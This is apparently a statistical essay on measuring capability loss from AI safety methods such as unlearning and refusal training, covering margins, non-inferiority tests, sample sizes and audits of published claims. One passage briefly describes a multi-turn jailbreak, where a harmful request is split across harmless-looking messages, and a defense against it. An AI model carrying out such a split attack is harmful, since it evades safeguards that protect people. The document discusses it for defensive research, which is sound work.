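Averages over models can mislead in the same way. When Attia and colleagues trained their four models on Palm, a set of cultural questions, scores on proverbs changed by an average of −0.46 points (interval −2.06 to 1.18). Scores fell by 3.70 and 3.03 points for the two models built for Arabic and rose by 3.20 and 1.68 points for the two multilingual models. Each model's score moved in the same direction under all three orders of the answer options, but these repeats used the same 198 proverbs, so they are not independent confirmation.

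MMLU is itself an average over 57 subjects. Its virology section has 166 questions, so a model could lose 30 points in virology while its MMLU score fell by only 0.35 points.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports a very similar case. It introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning, which means removing such knowledge from a trained model. The method, CUT, trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text resembles a novice's, while a penalty keeps its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text close to the original. CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell by 1.5 points. The last column of this table shows how much each subject contributed to that fall if all questions count equally.

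| MMLU subject | Questions | Before | After | Drop (points) | Effect on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 52.4 | 22.9 | 29.5 | 0.35 |
| Computer security | 100 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 13.0 | 0.09 |
| College biology | 144 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| All 57 subjects | 14,042 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After unlearning, the model did no better than chance on virology. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes accuracy on MMLU as "nearly untouched" in its web summary, which is a fair description of the average, but the paper itself acknowledges that CUT "unlearns too much".

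Some loss in virology may be unavoidable, or even intended, because basic and hazardous knowledge overlap. But the paper counts the loss of introductory virology as damage. It suggests that the Wikipedia text was part of the cause, because it didn't indicate which biology to keep. Adding harmless biology text is the obvious remedy, but it could make CUT less effective, because CUT worked better in practice when the text to keep was very different from the text to forget.

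The virology drop is large enough to remain significant after correction for all 57 subjects. Even the unpaired interval, the only one that can be calculated from the published accuracies, runs from about 20 to 39 points. The 13-point drop in computer security is less clear. Its unpaired interval runs from −0.6 to 26.6 points, and the same correction would weaken the evidence further. A team can largely avoid this problem by naming the few subjects closest to the removed knowledge before it sees the results, so that it corrects for perhaps four tests instead of 57.

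Checking all 57 subjects without a plan produces false alarms. With 10% churn, the drop on a 100-question subject has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so even a harmless method would typically show a drop of roughly six points in its worst subject. A claim that requires every subject to pass would have almost no chance of succeeding at this size, because a 100-question subject with no observed drop could rule out only losses above about five points.

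Recent unlearning papers still rely on the overall score. *EvoMU* (2026) removes hazardous biology knowledge and measures retained ability by overall MMLU accuracy. *ICCU* (2026) pools all 57 subjects to detect "collateral damage", although pooling is poor at detecting damage confined to one subject. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used 40% of MMLU, which would leave about 66 virology questions.

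*UnlearningSoup* (2026) also averages the benefit, by taking the square root of the average of the squared accuracies on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The original Zephyr-7B would score 55.4. A model that had lost its hazardous biology knowledge but kept all its cybersecurity knowledge would score 36.7, and so would a model with 36.7% on both tests. A reader who saw only this score could not tell whether a whole category of hazardous knowledge was still there.

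Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of subjects matters when comparing 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. They could rank the models clearly when they counted every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation, but when they counted each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth from the top. Counting each prompt as one observation gave clear ranks again, even with only 57 prompts.

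They conclude that differences between models vary more across subjects than across prompts. Part of the extra variation across subjects is ordinary item error, since each subject's score depends on 100 questions and each prompt's score on all 5,700. The models also came from different developers. A safety-trained model should differ from its original more uniformly across subjects, unless the training targets particular subjects, as unlearning does.

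The same calculation works for a drop. Suppose the drops in the 57 subjects of the invented example average 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average is $5/\sqrt{57}$, or 0.66 points, and the interval runs from −0.13 to 2.53. This interval is for the average drop across academic subjects of this kind, including those that MMLU leaves out.

The change in a single new subject is much less certain, and could plausibly be anything from a nine-point gain to an 11-point loss. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini make the same distinction for rankings. They first compute an interval for a model's rank on each task, then merge these into a wider interval that should contain its rank on an untested task.

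Neuhof and Benjamini suggest dropping subjects that don't help to separate the models, which could backfire in safety work. In their data, virology was one of these subjects, with almost all the models indistinguishable. A safety team that dropped it would lose the subject where CUT did the most damage. They do add a useful safeguard, splitting the data, or the 5% error allowance, between choosing the subjects and testing them.

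### Combining benchmarks in one test

Averaging is one of several ways to reach a single verdict on whether a model got worse on any benchmark. Kübler and colleagues applied three tests to each of their compressed models, all based on the losses $b$ and gains $c$ on each benchmark.

The pooled test applies McNemar's test, described earlier, to the total losses and gains. Every question has the same weight, so large benchmarks dominate the result.

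The max drop test computes $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ for each benchmark and keeps the largest value. To estimate how large this value would be by chance, the test replaces every changed answer with a fair coin flip, records the largest value across the benchmarks, and repeats this many times. This accounts for the number of benchmarks, so picking the worst one requires no further correction.

Fisher's method combines the one-sided p-values of the $T$ benchmarks into

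$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i.$$

If no benchmark got worse, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom, which gives the combined p-value. A few moderately small p-values can add up to a significant result even if none is significant alone.

Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 benchmarks with 10% churn to see when each test works best. The pooled test was the strongest when every benchmark lost 0.4 points. The max drop test was the strongest when one benchmark lost 1.6 points and the others lost nothing. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases.

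The example of a six-point drop behind a one-point average shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the drop is on GSM8K, with 119 losses and 40 gains, and the five unchanged benchmarks have 1,000 losses and 1,000 gains in total. On GSM8K alone, the p-value is below one in a billion. In the pooled test, the same net loss of 79 answers is out of 2,159 changes, and the p-value is just under 0.05. Adding a few more unaffected benchmarks would make the pooled result non-significant.

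One of the compressed models, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with its weights stored in 8 bits each, shows the same pattern in real data. Its pooled accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.21. But it lost 17 answers and gained four on GPQA, and lost ten and gained three on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. MMLU-Pro, which has ten times as many questions as GPQA, outweighed both with 138 losses and 163 gains. The max drop test and Fisher's method each gave a p-value of about 0.013.

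Kübler and colleagues ran all three tests and flagged a model if any p-value was below 0.05, which brings back the multiple-comparison problem. The false-alarm rate could reach 15%, although it was lower in the simulations. With a Bonferroni limit of 0.017, the 8-bit model would still count as worse. The 70-billion-parameter model behind the claim to detect 0.3-point drops would not, because its p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

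A team can avoid this by choosing one test in advance. The max drop test is probably the best choice for unlearning, where damage should be concentrated near the removed knowledge, while the pooled test suits training that might make a model slightly worse at everything. The team also has to decide how to group the questions, because splitting MMLU into 57 subjects changes the results of every test except the pooled one.

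### Choosing the best of several versions

Reporting only the best version of a method can hide a real drop. Suppose that a team trains eight versions, that each truly lowers the MMLU score by 1.2 points, and that the seed standard deviation is 0.8 points, as assumed earlier. The team reports the version with the smallest drop. If the measured drops are normally distributed, the smallest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations, or 1.1 points, below the true drop. The published drop would therefore average less than 0.1 points, and about 42% of such teams would report a gain.

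Choosing the better of two versions gives an average advantage of 0.5 points, and choosing the best of 20 gives 1.5. The advantage also grows when the benchmark is noisier. On GSM8K, randomness in generating each version's answers adds roughly 0.9 points of noise, so choosing the best of eight would make the method look about 1.7 points better than it is.

The usual interval around the best version's score doesn't account for any of this. For a version chosen in advance, an interval computed from the known seed spread contains the true drop 95% of the time. For the best of eight versions, it misses the true drop 18% of the time, almost always by making the drop look too small. Neuhof and Benjamini give the same warning about their rank intervals, which are valid for each model separately but not for a model picked because of its rank.

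Papers in this literature routinely choose the best of several settings. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes tuning a temperature setting for an unlearning method and taking "the best-performing value". *The WMDP Benchmark* compares methods by plotting their WMDP and MMLU scores from a search over many settings. Searches like these don't bias the final scores if those scores come from data that wasn't used to choose the setting.

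The claim determines what counts as separate data. A company that plans to release the winning checkpoint needs to test it on new questions, because some of its winning score may be luck with the questions used to choose it. The company keeps any benefit of luck from training, since that is in the checkpoint's weights. MMLU has about 1,500 validation questions, so a team can choose a version on those and report its score on the 14,042 test questions. With so few validation questions, the team may not pick the best version, but this doesn't bias the reported score.

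A claim about the method also requires new training runs. The team should retrain the chosen version several times with new seeds and report the average of those runs, excluding the run that led to its selection. This also applies under the all-must-pass rule, because if eight versions all have a true loss exactly equal to the margin on a benchmark, the chance that at least one of them passes its test is 34%.

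If the team picks the version with the best safety score and doesn't look at MMLU until the choice is final, luck on MMLU has much less influence on the choice. The safest version may still lose more MMLU accuracy than the others, but the reported drop will reflect that loss.

When new runs are impossible, the paper should at least report how many versions the team tried and how much their drops varied. A reader can then estimate how much the reported drop understates the true one because the team picked the version that scored best. For eight versions whose drops have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, this bias is at most about 1.1 points on average. It is smaller if the versions' true drops differ, because the selected version's lead is then partly real.

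## Setting an acceptable loss and sizing the evaluation

Calling a safety method "nearly free" implies that it reduces capability by less than some limit, and nobody can check the claim without knowing that limit. The limit is called the margin, and it is the largest capability loss that a team declares acceptable before it sees the results. It differs from the margin of error around an estimate. With a margin of 2 points, "nearly free" becomes "lowers the MMLU score by less than 2 points", which evidence can support or fail to support.

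### Testing a drop against a margin

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the method costs nothing and asks whether the data contradict it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the cost is at least as large as the margin, so a noisy evaluation counts against the team that wants to claim a small cost. For the two checkpoints in the invented example and a margin of 2 points, the steps are:

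1. Take the drop, 1.20 points, and its paired standard error, 0.27 points.
2. Subtract the drop from the margin, which leaves 0.80 points.
3. Divide by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{\text{margin} - \text{drop}}{SE} = \frac{2.00 - 1.20}{0.267} = 3.0.$$

4. Compare the result with 1.645, the value that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. Because 3.0 is larger, the test rejects a cost of 2 points or more (p = 0.001).

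With a margin of 1 point, $z$ is −0.7 and the test fails, as it must when the drop itself is above the margin.

An interval gives the same answers. Going 1.645 standard errors either side of the drop gives a 90% interval of 0.76 to 1.64 points, and the test passes for any margin above the upper end. The interval is 90% because the claim can be wrong in only one direction, and each end has a 5% chance of error. For these two checkpoints, the interval excludes zero, so the loss is real. The loss is within 2 points, because the whole interval is below 2, but it may or may not be within 1, because 1 lies inside the interval.

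An equivalence test also has to rule out a large gain. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* covers the formal version, known as TOST. One test must show that any loss is smaller than the margin, and the other must show the same for any gain. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −2 and 2 points, which it does here. A non-inferiority test usually suits a safety paper better, since few readers would object to a gain. An equivalence test makes sense when a gain would be suspicious, for example because exam questions might have leaked into the training data.

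The 1,000-question version of the invented evaluation, with the same drop and churn, shows what happens when there is too little data.

| Questions | 90% interval (points) | Loss above zero? | Within 2 points? | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 | 0.76 to 1.64 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −0.44 to 2.84 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Real evaluations produce both patterns. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models score equally well in both languages, within a margin of 10 points. Twelve models passed, although four of them had a significant language gap, of up to 4.8 points, under McNemar's test. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which studies AI agents that have to follow a policy, declared a margin of 0.10 on the agents' reward but had only 15 tasks. The average difference was almost exactly zero, yet four of the six variants failed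 the test because their intervals were too wide. The paper rightly describes this as a lack of data rather than evidence of harm. Two variants of the same configuration moved the reward by 0.133 in opposite directions.

### Where a margin can come from

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company tests a new drug against an established one, usually because a comparison with a placebo isn't an option. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) uses two limits on how much worse the new drug can be. The first, M1, is the benefit that the established drug can be relied on to have over a placebo. If its cure rate is at least 12 percentage points higher than a placebo's, a new drug that is 12 points worse might do nothing. The second, M2, is stricter and preserves a chosen fraction of the benefit. Preserving half would give a margin of 6 points.

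The fraction is a matter of judgement. In its comments on the draft guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, called the choice of M2 "subjective" and wanted M1 alone to be enough to show that a drug works. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version didn't offer a new definition.

For a benchmark, the closest equivalent to M1 is a difference that somebody already cares about. Suppose the model in the invented example beats the developer's previous release by 4 points on MMLU before safety training. A 4-point drop would cancel that gain, so a team that wants to keep at least half of it has a margin of 2 points. The gap to a competitor, or to the next smaller model in the range, could be used in the same way.

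*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) comes close to this reasoning. It set a margin of 5 points for differences within a group of eight models because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points. Most other justifications are weaker. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. This relates the margin to the spread of the scores but doesn't show whether a loss of that size would matter to anyone. A margin defined this way also grows when the scores get noisier.

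*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends its 2-point margin by comparing it with three clinical trials that had margins of about 3.5 to 12 points. One trial tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia and allowed 8 points. Two points is small by comparison, but doctors may accept a somewhat worse outcome in order to give children less medicine. An acceptable loss depends on the benefit that comes with it, so a method that prevents serious misuse could justify a larger margin than one that makes refusals more polite.

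The acceptable loss also depends on the purpose of the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures capability to check that a model's harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning reflect changed behaviour and not a loss of competence. The margin should therefore be smaller than any capability loss that could have produced those answers, even if customers would tolerate a larger one. A similar problem arises in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which used a 5-point margin but also counted effects of 5 points or more as meaningful. The paper acknowledges that passing such a test is compatible with an effect right at that threshold.

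The relative increase in errors that a margin in points allows also depends on the starting score. A fall from 70% to 68% raises the number of errors by 7%, while a fall from 95% to 93% raises it by 40%. When the original model scores near 100% on a test, a team should probably set a limit on additional errors, then convert it into points.

### The objection that every margin is arbitrary

A small change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03 on the same data. Few readers would have a view on which margin was right.

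But a team that calls a 1.2-point drop "negligible" has also set an acceptable loss, without stating it. If the team states its threshold, readers can disagree with it and still use the result. Stating it before seeing the data also stops the team from changing it to fit the result. The temptation to do so is strong, because almost anyone who found an upper limit of 1.64 points would consider 2 points a reasonable margin.

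The upper limit doesn't depend on the margin, so a paper can report it and let readers apply a stricter or looser margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly declared a margin of 5 points but also reported the smallest margin that each comparison would have passed. One comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 needed 7 points, so the paper described the result as near-parity rather than a match. The best set-up with GPT-4.1 needed 12 points. Each result came from a single run at temperature zero, so these figures don't include generation noise.

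A team that reports the upper limit still needs a margin, because someone has to decide whether a loss of 1.64 points is acceptable. If the team can't justify a single margin, it can set two in advance, such as 1 point for a product that competes on exam performance and 3 points for an internal tool, and report the result against each.

### How many questions the test needs

To pass a non-inferiority test, the drop plus 1.645 standard errors has to stay below the margin. The measured drop will sometimes exceed the true cost by luck, so the team needs some room to spare. For 80% power the extra room is 0.842 standard errors, because a bell curve stays below that value 80% of the time. The true cost must therefore lie 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, standard errors below the margin. The paired standard error is roughly the square root of the churn divided by the number of questions, so the required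 number is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \text{churn}}{(\text{margin} - \text{true cost})^2}.$$

Churn, margin and cost all go in as fractions, so 2 points is 0.02. If the true cost is zero, the denominator is just the margin squared. With 10% churn, the formula gives these numbers of questions:

| True cost | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
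| 0 | 6,180 | 1,550 | 250 |
| 0.5 points | 24,700 | 2,750 | 310 |
| 1.2 points | Not possible | 9,660 | 430 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, and it is much harder to show that a loss is within the margin when the true loss is close to it than when the true loss is zero. A team that expects to lose about a point therefore needs more than the 1,550 questions in the table, which would give it far less than an 80% chance of passing at a 2-point margin.

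Most teams use existing benchmarks and can't choose the number of questions, so we can solve the formula for the margin instead. The next table gives the smallest margin that a harmless method would have an 80% chance of passing, again with 10% churn.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest workable margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 |
| A tenth of MMLU | 1,400 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.2 |
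| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5.6 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | About 14 |

If a paper sets a limit of less than a 2-point drop on GPQA Diamond, one pass through the benchmark will therefore seldom show that the method meets it, even if the method is harmless. Requiring the method to pass on every benchmark makes this harder, because each test then needs a higher chance of success. Raising that chance from 80% to 99% takes about two and a half times as many questions.

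### Item counts don't replace training runs

The formula covers only the questions, which is enough for a claim about one checkpoint. A claim about the method also has to allow for seed variance. The requirement is easier to apply when it is stated for the total standard error, which must be no larger than

$$\frac{\text{margin} - \text{true cost}}{2.49}.$$

With a margin of 2 points and a true drop of 1.2, the standard error can be at most 0.32 points. Question sampling on the full MMLU contributes 0.27 points. Because the errors combine as squares, this leaves about 0.18 points for everything else. With the seed standard deviation of 0.8 points assumed earlier, a team would need about 20 training runs to get the seed error that low. Even with unlimited benchmark questions, it would need seven.

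With the same invented data, the checkpoint therefore meets the 2-point margin but the method does not, because including the seed error raises the upper limit from a single run from 1.64 to about 2.6 points. If a team trained eight times and again found an average drop of 1.2 points with a spread of 0.8, the upper limit would be about 1.9 points and the method would pass. With five runs, the limit would be about 2.1 points and the method would narrowly fail.

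### Singh's audit of claims about compressed models

Papers on model compression, like safety papers, often claim that a change to a model left its abilities almost intact. Singh collected public per-question results for 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, covering models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but individual answers still changed in 128 of these. In the most extreme case, the compressed model got 34 of 198 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got another 34 right that the original had missed.

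The factor of five is partly due to the small size of the tests. Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,311 cover single MMLU subjects, which average 246 questions. With 12% churn on a test of that size, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 1.5 points about half the time. On a full benchmark, much of this noise would cancel out and the factor could be much higher, as in the invented example, where it is about eight. Small tests also help explain why about 71% of the comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

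Singh used the observed churn to calculate how many questions an equivalence test needs. For a 2-point margin, MMLU requires 2,164 questions at the median churn of 14.0% and 4,005 at the upper-quartile churn of 25.9%. Difficulty matters only if it affects churn. GPQA is the harder exam but requires only 749 questions, because fewer answers changed. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is still far too short.

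These figures are too low for the equivalence test that Singh names. The formula uses 1.645 and 0.842, as in the non-inferiority formula above, but an equivalence test can fail in either direction. When the true difference is zero, 80% power allows a 10% chance of failure on each side, so 0.842 should be 1.282. This raises the MMLU figure from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. With 2,164, the chance of passing is only about 60%. The GSM8K figure rises from 1,184 to about 1,640, more than the benchmark's 1,319 questions. The appendix explaining the formula justifies 1.645 but doesn't discuss 0.842.

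*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives an equivalence formula that uses the same shortcut as Singh. The shortcut is nearly right when the true difference is far from zero, because then only one side of the test is likely to fail. Singh's tables are also correct without changes for a non-inferiority test, the test most safety papers need.

Singh also audited published claims that compression left a model's quality equal or almost equal to the original's. He found 17 in research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documentation, and excluded one that did not meet the rules. None of the 16 sources had stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six gave a figure measured afterwards. No source released per-question results for the tasks behind its claim, although three released them for other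 tasks.

Singh applied a uniform 2-point margin to the 11 claims that reported enough to assess. Ten had used enough questions. The exception, the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010, though 1,838 would have been enough if churn was slightly lower than Singh assumed. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 wouldn't change the verdict on the other ten, which could all detect differences of 1 point or less. The audit therefore suggests that most of these evaluations were large enough, but that their authors didn't say what they were testing for and readers couldn't check the result. The sample is small, and Singh had to estimate every churn rate from other models because no source reported one.

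Taking the margin from the results can change the audit's findings considerably. For ten days, an earlier published version of Singh's audit used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, and four claims counted as having too few questions. When Singh went back to a 2-point margin throughout, only one claim did.

Singh's final experiment is relevant to training runs. Both GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five different samples, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. On the full MMLU, the variation between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. Compression isn't safety training, but the result shows that one checkpoint's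 score can be a poor guide to the method, even when a very large test measures that score precisely.

Singh proposes that authors who claim equivalence should:

- declare a margin
- run the paired test at that margin
- report the churn beside the net difference
- compare the number of questions used with the number required
- release the per-question results

A safety paper could adopt all five items on the list without running anything new, if it had chosen the margin beforehand and saved its outputs. But the list omits the number of training runs, which is surprising given the experiment with GPTQ and AWQ.

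### Yuan's test with a declared margin

Yuan's study of DPO, the source of some of the seed variances given earlier, is a rare alignment-tax paper that set a margin in advance. Yuan trained the model Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of better and worse answers about company financial filings, with an added term in the training objective that kept the better answers likely. Yuan then measured three abilities with 160 questions each.

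The plan set an equivalence margin of 5 points. For each task, the 90% intervals over training seeds and over questions both had to lie within that margin, and at least seven of the eight seeds had to show a change of no more than 5 points. Yuan had seen pilot results for two of the seeds, but not the other six, before finalizing the plan.

| Task | Score before | Average drop | Interval over seeds | Interval over questions | Within 5 points? |
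|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.50 | 0.55 | −0.98 to 2.07 | −0.86 to 1.80 | Yes |
| Write a software command | 98.75 | 3.52 | 2.47 to 4.56 | 1.95 to 5.31 | Not shown |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.75 | 30.16 | 24.66 to 35.65 | 25.47 to 34.92 | No |

The command-writing task shows why both intervals matter. It passed on the interval across seeds but failed on the interval across questions, because the losses were concentrated in a few questions that the model missed repeatedly across runs. Combining the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares would put the upper limit on the loss at about 2.6 points for extraction and 5.5 for command writing, which would not change either result.

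A single run could have been misleading. Across seeds, the drop ranged from 1.88 to 6.25 points on command writing and from 17 to 45 on sorting queries.

Yuan describes the 5-point margin as "researcher judgment", and it is hard to defend for tasks on which the model was nearly perfect before training. The model got 2 of the 160 commands wrong before training and almost 8 on average afterwards, so its error rate nearly quadrupled while the average drop stayed below 5 points. The verdict is also sensitive to the choice of margin. The command task would have passed all three requirements with a 6-point margin, and none of the tasks would have passed with a 2-point margin.

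The study provides little evidence about how much capability is lost to safety training itself. It covers one small model, of which training changed only 0.034% of the parameters. The data contained no safety examples or refusals, and all three tests require answers in an exact format. There was no control run without the term that protected the better answers. The dates on the plan come from Yuan's own records, without an independent timestamp. But the study does show that a single researcher can complete eight runs and declare a margin, at least for a model of this size, and that the same training can leave one ability intact while ruining another.

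### How acceptable losses add up

A developer rarely applies just one safety method. It might filter the pretraining data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, unlearn hazardous knowledge and then add a classifier. If each step lowers the true MMLU score by 1.2 points and the developer tests each one separately against a 2-point margin, all four can pass. If the losses added up, the finished system would score 4.8 points lower than the original.

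The same thing can happen over time when each release serves as the baseline for the next. A series of acceptable losses can make a model much worse than the first release, even though no single test fails. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this "biocreep", where a slightly worse drug becomes the standard that the next one has to match.

Ordinary significance tests protect no better against a series of small losses. A one-sided test on the full MMLU would miss a true loss of 0.4 points more than half the time, and ten such losses would add up to 4 points.

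The capability losses from different methods don't necessarily add up exactly. If two methods make the model refuse the same virology questions, those questions count only once in the combined loss. Methods might also interact, for example if training makes the model's answers longer and a classifier is more likely to block long answers. In either case, testing each method separately can't show the total loss.

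A developer can divide the total allowed loss among the methods, but each test then needs many more questions. If four methods share a limit of 2 points, each has a margin of half a point, and at 10% churn each test needs about 24,700 questions, more than MMLU has. Comparing the finished system directly with the original model takes far fewer. Churn will probably be higher after four changes, but even at 20% a 2-point margin needs only about 3,100 questions if the true total loss is zero. For this comparison, the developer must have kept the original checkpoint, or at least its per-question results. Researchers testing a single method can't know what else a developer will apply, but they can report how much the score drops when the method is added to a model that already has the usual safety training.

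## What safety papers report and what their numbers support

Most of the checks described so far need only a few extra numbers in a results table. Across several reviews, the share of language-model papers that report or acknowledge uncertainty ranges from 16% to 94%, largely because the reviews counted different things.

### What the reviews counted

*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) reviews more than 2,000 works from 2020 to mid-2024, starting from papers that cite OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4 report. Of the works reviewed, 57% claimed state-of-the-art results, and only a quarter of those used statistical tests to support their claims. Tests were more common in papers that made no such claim.

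These figures are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the papers. De Wynter checked 100 papers by hand for each criterion and found that the labels were right about 92% of the time on average, though accuracy varied widely between criteria. If GPT-4o mislabelled 8% of the papers with statistical tests and 8% of those without, a measured share of 25% would mean a true share of about 20%.

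The figure of 16% that Ulurmak and Kurban cite comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six conference series down to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts read these papers and found that 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 16% is also a rough figure, because when two reviewers read the same sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 over all the questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

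The 94% comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Almost all of the benchmark papers acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. A warning that results may vary doesn't help a reader decide whether a 1.2-point drop is noise. Yu and colleagues found that most of the practical precautions were checks on whether graders agreed, and that few papers repeated runs or varied the prompts.

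None of these reviews measured how safety papers report utility scores. De Wynter's collection includes some safety papers but doesn't report on them separately, and the other two reviews cover papers that introduce tests rather than safety methods. No one seems to have published a count for utility scores in safety-method papers. The closest substitute is probably Singh's audit of compression claims, in which none of the 16 sources had declared a margin.

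Even a count that covered the right papers could mislead. A paper would count as using statistical tests if it tested whether its method improves safety, even if it reported its utility scores without uncertainty intervals.

### Four papers side by side

The table below compares three recent safety-method papers with Yuan's study of preference training, which set a margin in advance. The three papers are *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) and *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025). They make different kinds of claims and report enough figures for a partial check. Four examples are too few to show how common these practices are.

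| Paper | Method | Utility benchmarks | Reported change (points) | Training runs per model | Interval or test | Authors' wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Model commits to comply or refuse before it replies | Six, with 541 to 14,042 questions | Average: from a 0.56 drop to a 0.45 gain | One reported | About ±1.0 on each average, none on the drop | "Utility is preserved" |
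| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining text about well-behaved AI systems | Seven | Average: drop of 2 to 4 | One | None | "marginal effect" |
| Dineen and colleagues | Rewards based on a list of 167 questions | Three, including GSM8K (1,319 questions) | GSM8K: gain of 4.09 | One reported | None in the text | "virtually no cost" |
| Yuan | Preference training that protects the better answers | Three tasks of 160 questions | Drops of 0.55, 3.52 and 30.16 | Eight | Intervals over seeds and over questions, 5-point margin | "Graded" tax |

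### Overlapping intervals as evidence of no change

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Ma and colleagues trained a model to resist this by making it write two lines before every reply, one about what the user really wants and one that commits it to a decision. They used a self-verified reward, which checks the decision against what the researchers already know about the conversation, and an external reward, which comes from a judge model. With the external reward, the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct rose from 59.9% to 92.9%.

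The paper gives a 95% interval for every score in its main table. Each average over the six utility benchmarks has a margin of about one point. Because these averages are close to those of the original models, the paper concludes that none of the methods it tested, including six earlier ones, "meaningfully changes capability".

The paper also reports the score on each benchmark, and the table gives the drops for the Llama model. "Fine-tuning" is a comparison method that trains the model on safe replies it wrote itself. The margins are unpaired because the paper doesn't report how many individual answers changed.

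| Benchmark | Questions | Margin of error for a drop | Fine-tuning | Self-verified reward | External reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.1 | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 3.3 | 3.32 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.5 | 0.00 | −2.50 | 0.38 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.27 |
| IFEval | 541 | 5.9 | 1.85 | −1.29 | 2.59 |
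| **Average** | | 1.5 | 1.35 | −0.45 | 0.56 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average by 1.35 points, which is within the margin of 1.5. But the HellaSwag score fell by more than its own margin, the Winogrande score by slightly more than its margin, and the MMLU score by close to its margin. Combining the results from all six benchmarks with Fisher's method gives a p-value of about 0.003.

This is the largest average drop among the 16 trained models in the paper, so it needs a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni threshold for 16 comparisons is 0.0031, almost exactly the p-value. But the unpaired errors are probably much too large, so a paired test would probably give a far smaller p-value. The fine-tuned model very likely did get worse. The decline is hard to see in the average because IFEval, an instruction-following test, counts as much as MMLU even though it has only 541 prompts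 and a very noisy score.

For the two new methods, Ma and colleagues' evidence is stronger than the argument they base on it. The external-reward model's average drop on Llama has a one-sided upper limit of about 1.8 points, even with errors treated as unpaired, and the limits for the self-verified model and both Qwen3-8B models are lower. If they had set a 2-point margin on the average in advance, all four models would have passed. The external-reward Llama model would still have failed a 2-point margin on IFEval, where it lost a net 14 prompts and the upper limit is about 7.6 points.

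All of this applies to one checkpoint per method.

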